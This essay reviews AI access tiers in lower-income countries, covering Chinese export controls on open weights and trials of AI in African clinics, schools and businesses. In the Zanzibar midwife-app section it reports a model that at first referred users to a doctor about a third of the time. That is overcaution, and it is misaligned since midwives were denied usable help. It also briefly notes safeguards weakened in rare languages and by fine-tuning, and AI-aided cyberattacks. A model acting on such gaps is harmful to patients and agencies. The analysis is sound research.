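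Sharma accepts that a weight file differs from a telephone switch, because the supplier gives up control of it. But users can still depend on foreign suppliers for chips, cloud servers, training and funding. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt alongside an Arabic language model, and has promised training for 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. American companies run similar schemes. African national AI projects already rely heavily on American clouds and grants, so even a project built on open weights can lose its servers because of a decision made abroad.

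For now, switching is fairly easy. Sharma notes that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days rather than years, and that the main regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately combine American and Chinese bases. A ministry can stay able to switch by keeping its own training data and test questions. But a country that can't train a leading model still has to wait for someone else to publish the next one. Sharma considers this the most serious dependence, and it is harder to avoid.

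### Whether open releases will continue

China publishes most of the strongest open-weight models, so users elsewhere depend on Beijing continuing to allow their release. In July 2026, its commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the options went as far as barring public release (CNAS, 2026). Nine days after Reuters reported the talks, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

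On 16 October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES described the targets in *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). The proposal treats the tiers of access very differently, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026):

- **Apps, websites and APIs** would stay outside the controls, so Chinese companies could keep selling hosted access abroad.
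- **Technology that is already public**, including through open-source releases, would also be exempt.
- **New exports of open-source technology** would go through a simplified licensing process.
- **Overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology** would come under the controls.

The strictest rules might have little effect on open releases. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on key sensitive national data and behind agents that serve defence or core government work. Companies would be unlikely to publish such technology anyway. The licensing rule matters more, because officials could delay or refuse permission for a powerful new model even if they approved most others.

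In October, the CNAS article *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a possible shift in China's long support for open weights. Two months earlier, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) had said that policy seemed to be heading toward a system in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. But Cheung and Wang also explain that Beijing has reasons to keep most models open, since open releases partly make up for China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers widely used models to design for.

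People have predicted a Chinese clampdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) noted in August that Chinese developers were still releasing open-weight models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, while the public consultation on the export controls was still open. China will therefore most likely keep publishing good models but hold back some of the very best, particularly those with strong hacking skills.

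Other suppliers could replace only part of what China publishes. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, calls Mistral the closest thing to a leading open-weight developer outside the United States and China, and counts six national model projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's models. It says many other projects would need a new base if Meta kept its future frontier models closed. Three of the six Mistral-based projects are in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, which can afford to start again more easily than Malawi can.

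Models that users had already downloaded would become outdated faster in some jobs than in others. An assistant that gives sound advice on malaria in Swahili will still be useful in three years if somebody updates the guidelines in its prompt, but a model that a bank uses to find flaws in its software will fall behind as attackers get better models. If Beijing stopped the release of new weights but still allowed API access, as its draft would permit, the bank could rent the newer Chinese model. It would then depend on Beijing much as Anthropic's foreign customers depended on Washington in June.

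## What field studies in lower-income countries show

Researchers have run randomised trials of hosted models in African clinics, schools and small businesses. Pupils learned more. Clinicians kept better notes, but their patients were not clearly healthier. Business owners did better or worse depending on how well they were doing before. Open-weight models also reach many people in the region, particularly pregnant women, but the evidence on these models is mainly usage figures and experts' ratings of sample answers.

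### A second opinion in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Many patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its records software. When an officer types notes about a patient, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's identifying details. The model comments on the diagnosis and treatment, and shows a red alert, which the officer can ignore, if something looks wrong or harmful.

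OpenAI and Penda published an early study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Across nearly 40,000 visits, the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether the tool improved patients' health. The researchers gave it to 52 of 103 officers, chosen at random, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

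Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. But the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the tool appeared to prevent about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The tool may therefore have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

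The tool did improve the officers' work. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group. They also checked 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the model's advice safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But the officers fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases, which limited how much it could help patients. The experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

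A 14-day trial can also miss benefits that take longer to appear. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. Treating the defect early could help the child for years, but it might not change whether the trial counted the child's treatment as a failure within two weeks.

The model cost about four cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the software, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Penda already audited its officers' work regularly, so a rural public clinic might have more room to improve. It might also have worse internet access and no electronic records to connect the model to.

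### Tutoring in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

The evidence is more encouraging in schools. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks in 2024, pupils aged about 15 practised English after school with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. They worked in pairs, and teachers gave them opening prompts that told the chatbot to act as a tutor. The project used the app tier because Copilot was free and needed little preparation.

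Pupils offered the sessions scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who were not, a gain that would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. They scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the schools' own end-of-year English exam, and 0.31 higher on the project's whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills.

De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That sounds large partly because pupils in low- and middle-income countries learn little in an ordinary school year. According to *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, such conversions appear to rely on an estimate that these pupils gain only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year in literacy.

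Only 64% of the 657 pupils assigned to the sessions and 50% of the 671 in the comparison group took the final test. The trial understated the benefit if the comparison pupils who took the test were unusually keen, and overstated it if struggling pupils left the AI group. The researchers adjusted for earlier exam marks, but this can't fully correct for differences in motivation. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the analysis for the World Bank and reproduced every result, which confirms the calculations but can't replace the missing data. The comparison group also had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from up to 18 hours of supervised English practice rather than from the chatbot.

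A newer trial in Sierra Leone dealt with the problem of extra time by using AI within normal lessons. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms. For eight weeks in late 2025, half the classrooms used Gemini's tutoring mode in about half of their maths lessons, while the rest continued as usual. The AI group gained 0.26 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. Google has an interest in a good result, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and paid an outside organisation to write and run the tests. According to the AEA RCT Registry, 1,423 pupils, 81% of those enrolled, had results from both tests.

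Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The benefit grew by about 0.2 for each standard deviation a pupil started above average. If that pattern held across the class, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, and a pupil who started one above gained about 0.45. In Nigeria, too, stronger pupils and those from better-off homes gained more, though weaker and poorer pupils still benefited. Many of the poorer pupils had rarely or never used a computer before the sessions. Girls gained more than boys, but one low-scoring girls' school may account for much of that difference.

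Lesson design may matter as much as the choice of model. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in Türkiye in which pupils who used a language model as a crutch learned less, while prompts designed to protect learning gave better results. In both African trials, teachers planned or guided the sessions, so the results don't show what would happen if a school gave pupils a chatbot without that support.

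### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

The Kenyan business trial shows that average results can hide losses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements. They randomly assigned some owners a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp and gave the others a business guide. Only one owner in the whole sample mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business.

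The API let the researchers add instructions suited to Kenya. For example, a business owner who asked about raising money might hear about a chama, an informal savings group, instead of venture capital. The researchers chose WhatsApp because nearly 90% of Kenyans use it and messages are cheap.

The adviser had no detectable effect on average revenues and profits. According to the trial's published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser. Those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better.

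Weaker and stronger performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker performers were especially likely to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which can lose money if the business has a different problem. Stronger performers chose more specific ideas, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or selling a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

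A more accurate model might not have solved this problem, because plausible general advice can be wrong for a particular shop. The adviser might have done better if it had asked about the business first and recommended one or two changes instead of three to five each time. The median owner in the trial was 26 and had a college degree, so the results may underestimate the difficulty for owners with less education.

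### Open-weight models for mothers and midwives

The best-known open-weight project in the region belongs to Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan organisation that answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers by text message. Jacaranda fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 to work in Swahili. AI4D's *Revolutionizing Maternal Healthcare with AI* lists among its principles supporting neglected languages and sharing results with other health projects. Open weights suited both aims, and Jacaranda has published its model for others to adapt.

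The available figures describe how much people use the service, and they come mostly from organisations with an interest in it:

- *Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings*, which describes the system, reports that the model handles over 12,000 questions a day.
- AWS, which supplies Jacaranda's databases, reports that the model can respond to 70% of the questions the service receives.
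- Jacaranda estimates the full cost at about a dollar per user until a year after birth, according to Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS*.
- Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* explains that the foundation supports the project because of evidence from serving 3 million mothers that two-way chat helps them seek care. It also mentions an internal yearly study of changes in behaviour.

None of these figures shows that the model made mothers or babies healthier. Even if women who use the service seek care sooner, that may be partly because human staff handle the urgent cases. Jacaranda could test the model's effect by having it answer routine questions for some women while staff answered them for others, then comparing how many in each group went to a clinic when they needed to.

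Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) trained two adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, one for maternal health and one for vaccination. The Nigerian organisation HelpMum published their study, *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*. Two doctors compared each fine-tuned model with the original on 100 questions, without knowing which model had written which answer.

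| | Maternal health: original | Maternal health: fine-tuned | Vaccination: original | Vaccination: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.07 | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| Medical errors flagged | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Safety concerns flagged | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Answers unsuited to the local setting | 2 | 1 | 6 | 16 |

Fine-tuning improved one model and made the other more dangerous. Most of the vaccination model's safety problems involved keeping vaccines cold. One doctor noted that the model underestimated the time limits on using a prepared vaccine during a power cut.

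The training data probably explains much of the difference. The maternal model learned from over 36,000 questions and answers, about a third of them compiled by a doctor. The vaccination model learned from about 9,000 examples, of which GPT-4o wrote 89% from web pages and clinicians contributed none. But the datasets differed in both size and quality, so the study can't show which mattered more. Both doctors worked for HelpMum and were co-authors, a conflict of interest that makes the bad result for one of HelpMum's own models more believable.

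MAM-AI is a phone app designed to answer questions from midwives in Zanzibar without an internet connection. Clinics there can't count on a connection, and mobile data is expensive (Ren, 2026, *MAM-AI*). The app finds relevant passages in 87 guideline documents, and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 E4B uses them to write an answer. Everything runs on the phone, so patients' details stay there.

Ren compared two models small enough for a phone. The more helpful one made dangerous errors, so Ren chose the other, which followed the guidelines more closely. At first it told users to see a doctor about a third of the time, which is little use to a midwife who may be the only professional available. New instructions reduced the rate to about 3% with almost no increase in unsafe answers. A planned field test did not take place, so all the evidence comes from answers to test questions, which another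 AI model marked.

Projects for South Asian languages are at a similar stage. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal health assistant built for an Indian WhatsApp service in English, Hindi and Assamese. The developers tested the assistant on 781 questions women had sent to the service, but the test did not measure the women's health.

### What the studies show about access tiers

The results so far favour hosted models only in the sense that researchers have tested them more thoroughly.

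| Project | Tier and model | Why the tier suited the project | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda Health, Kenya | API, GPT-4o | Fitted into existing records software | Randomised trial of patients' health |
| School tutoring, Nigeria | App, Copilot with GPT-4 | Free and ready to use | Randomised trial of test scores |
| School tutoring, Sierra Leone | App, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Google was testing its own product | Randomised trial of test scores |
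| Business adviser, Kenya | API, GPT-4 | Could add local instructions and use WhatsApp | Randomised trial of revenues and profits |
| Jacaranda Health, Kenya | Open weights, fine-tuned Llama 3 | Could adapt the model to Swahili and share it | Usage figures and an internal study |
| HelpMum, Nigeria | Open weights, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 | Could adapt the model to Nigerian health care | Doctors' ratings of sample answers |
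| MAM-AI, Zanzibar | Open weights, Gemma 4 on a phone | Works offline and keeps questions private | Tests on sample questions |

Comparing the rows won't show which tier works best, because the projects also differ in their users and models. Penda's tool advises trained clinicians, whereas Jacaranda's answers mothers directly. The models date from 2023 to 2026, and a project that used a better model might have done better at any tier. Google replaced the model during the Sierra Leone trial, so that result is an average over two versions. None of the projects used hosted fine-tuning.

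A study in Rwanda made a fairer comparison by giving different models the same questions. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from community health workers, and experts rated answers to about 500 of them on 11 measures. In English, the hosted models Gemini 2 and GPT-4o averaged 4.56 and 4.53 out of 5, compared with 4.16 for the open-weight DeepSeek R1 and 3.99 for Meditron-70B, an open medical model. All four models outscored local clinicians, partly because the raters seemed to prefer longer answers.

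The study measured the quality of particular models, and newer open models might close the gap. It did not measure most of the practical differences between the tiers, such as lost connections, maintenance and the freedom to retrain.

A trial that separated these effects could randomly assign similar clinics to five groups. One would have no AI, and the others would use the same screen and guidelines with one of these set-ups:

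- a leading closed model through an API
- an open-weight model run by an outside host
- the same open-weight model on a computer in the clinic
- a version fine-tuned on local conversations, also in the clinic

Comparing the hosted and local copies of the unmodified open model would show the effect of where it runs, because the weights would be identical. Comparing the two local set-ups would show the effect of fine-tuning. The closed model and the hosted copy of the open one would both depend on the internet, so differences between them would mostly come from the models. Researchers could first screen candidate models on test cases like those in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), which used 507 cases to compare open and closed models with Kenyan clinicians.

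The trial would have to be very large. By a standard formula, detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 patients in each group, and more after adjusting for similarities among patients of the same clinician. Detecting a difference of two failures per 1,000 between two AI systems would take about 54,000 in each group. A more affordable trial could compare the quality of treatment plans, dangerous errors, time out of service and total cost. It should last at least a year to cover power cuts, staff changes and perhaps the withdrawal of a hosted model.

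Even without such a trial, the projects show that useful services don't need the open models that worry security researchers most. Jacaranda, HelpMum and MAM-AI all built on models well below the frontier. Ren found that scores on one set of health questions rose about fivefold between the phone-sized model and one with 30 billion weights, but little from there to the best models. Rules that restricted only the most dangerous models to hosted access would therefore probably not have affected these projects. A scheme like MAIAM could still restrict them, because it also rates the stakes of the field where people use a model.

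### Errors and weak safeguards in local languages

A model can write good Swahili and still have weak safeguards in that language. In Rwanda, the average rating fell by only 0.15 points when the experts tested four of the models in Kinyarwanda, although Meditron's answers were unusable. But the questions came from health workers who wanted help, so the study didn't test whether the models would refuse harmful requests. Its results therefore don't contradict the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning about languages that are rare in training data.

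Hosted tiers add filters, but these help only if they work in the user's language. A provider that tests its filters mainly in English may not notice that they miss threats in Kinyarwanda. An organisation that downloads a model has to do all of this testing itself, and fine-tuning can weaken the model's original refusals. Ren withdrew the Swahili version of MAM-AI's instructions because nobody had evaluated the app in Swahili. This was cautious, but midwives who prefer Swahili had to wait.

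HelpMum's vaccination model shows why general impressions are a poor test of safety. The doctors flagged five times as many safety concerns with it as with the original model, but gave the two almost the same overall preference scores. A small organisation that asked a few clinicians which model they preferred could have released the more dangerous one.

Small tests can also miss rare errors that add up at scale. If Jacaranda's model answers 70% of 12,000 daily questions, it writes about 8,400 answers a day. If one in 200 of those answers were dangerous, a hypothetical rate, mothers would receive about 42 dangerous answers a day. A test of 100 questions would still have a 61% chance of finding none, and it would take about 600 questions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Testing therefore has to continue after launch. Jacaranda uses an automated system to check the quality of answers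 and keeps human staff involved, but a group that downloads its published model does not get the staff or their experience.

### Exposure to cyberattacks

Field trials can't measure the harm that AI does to people who aren't in them. For example, an AI-assisted attack may harm a hospital patient who has never used a chatbot, and no trial of tutoring or medical advice would record that harm.

Poorer countries may be more exposed to such attacks if they have fewer security specialists and older software. Slow updates would give attackers with a model like GLM-5.3 more time to exploit each flaw after its patch is released. These attackers can use published weights against a clinic in Malawi as easily as against a bank in London, even if only the bank had time to prepare.

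Keeping models hosted doesn't remove this danger. For example, a Claude user stole citizens' identity records from a North African government agency. Anthropic could ban the accounts, but that could not recover the records.

Attackers can also target health projects. Jacaranda's messages may reveal a pregnancy or an illness, and Penda's officers depend on a cloud-based records system. Running a model inside the clinic keeps patients' questions away from an AI provider but makes the clinic responsible for securing another computer. A funder that pays for fine-tuning should budget for updates, backups and someone to respond to a break-in, whichever tier the project uses.
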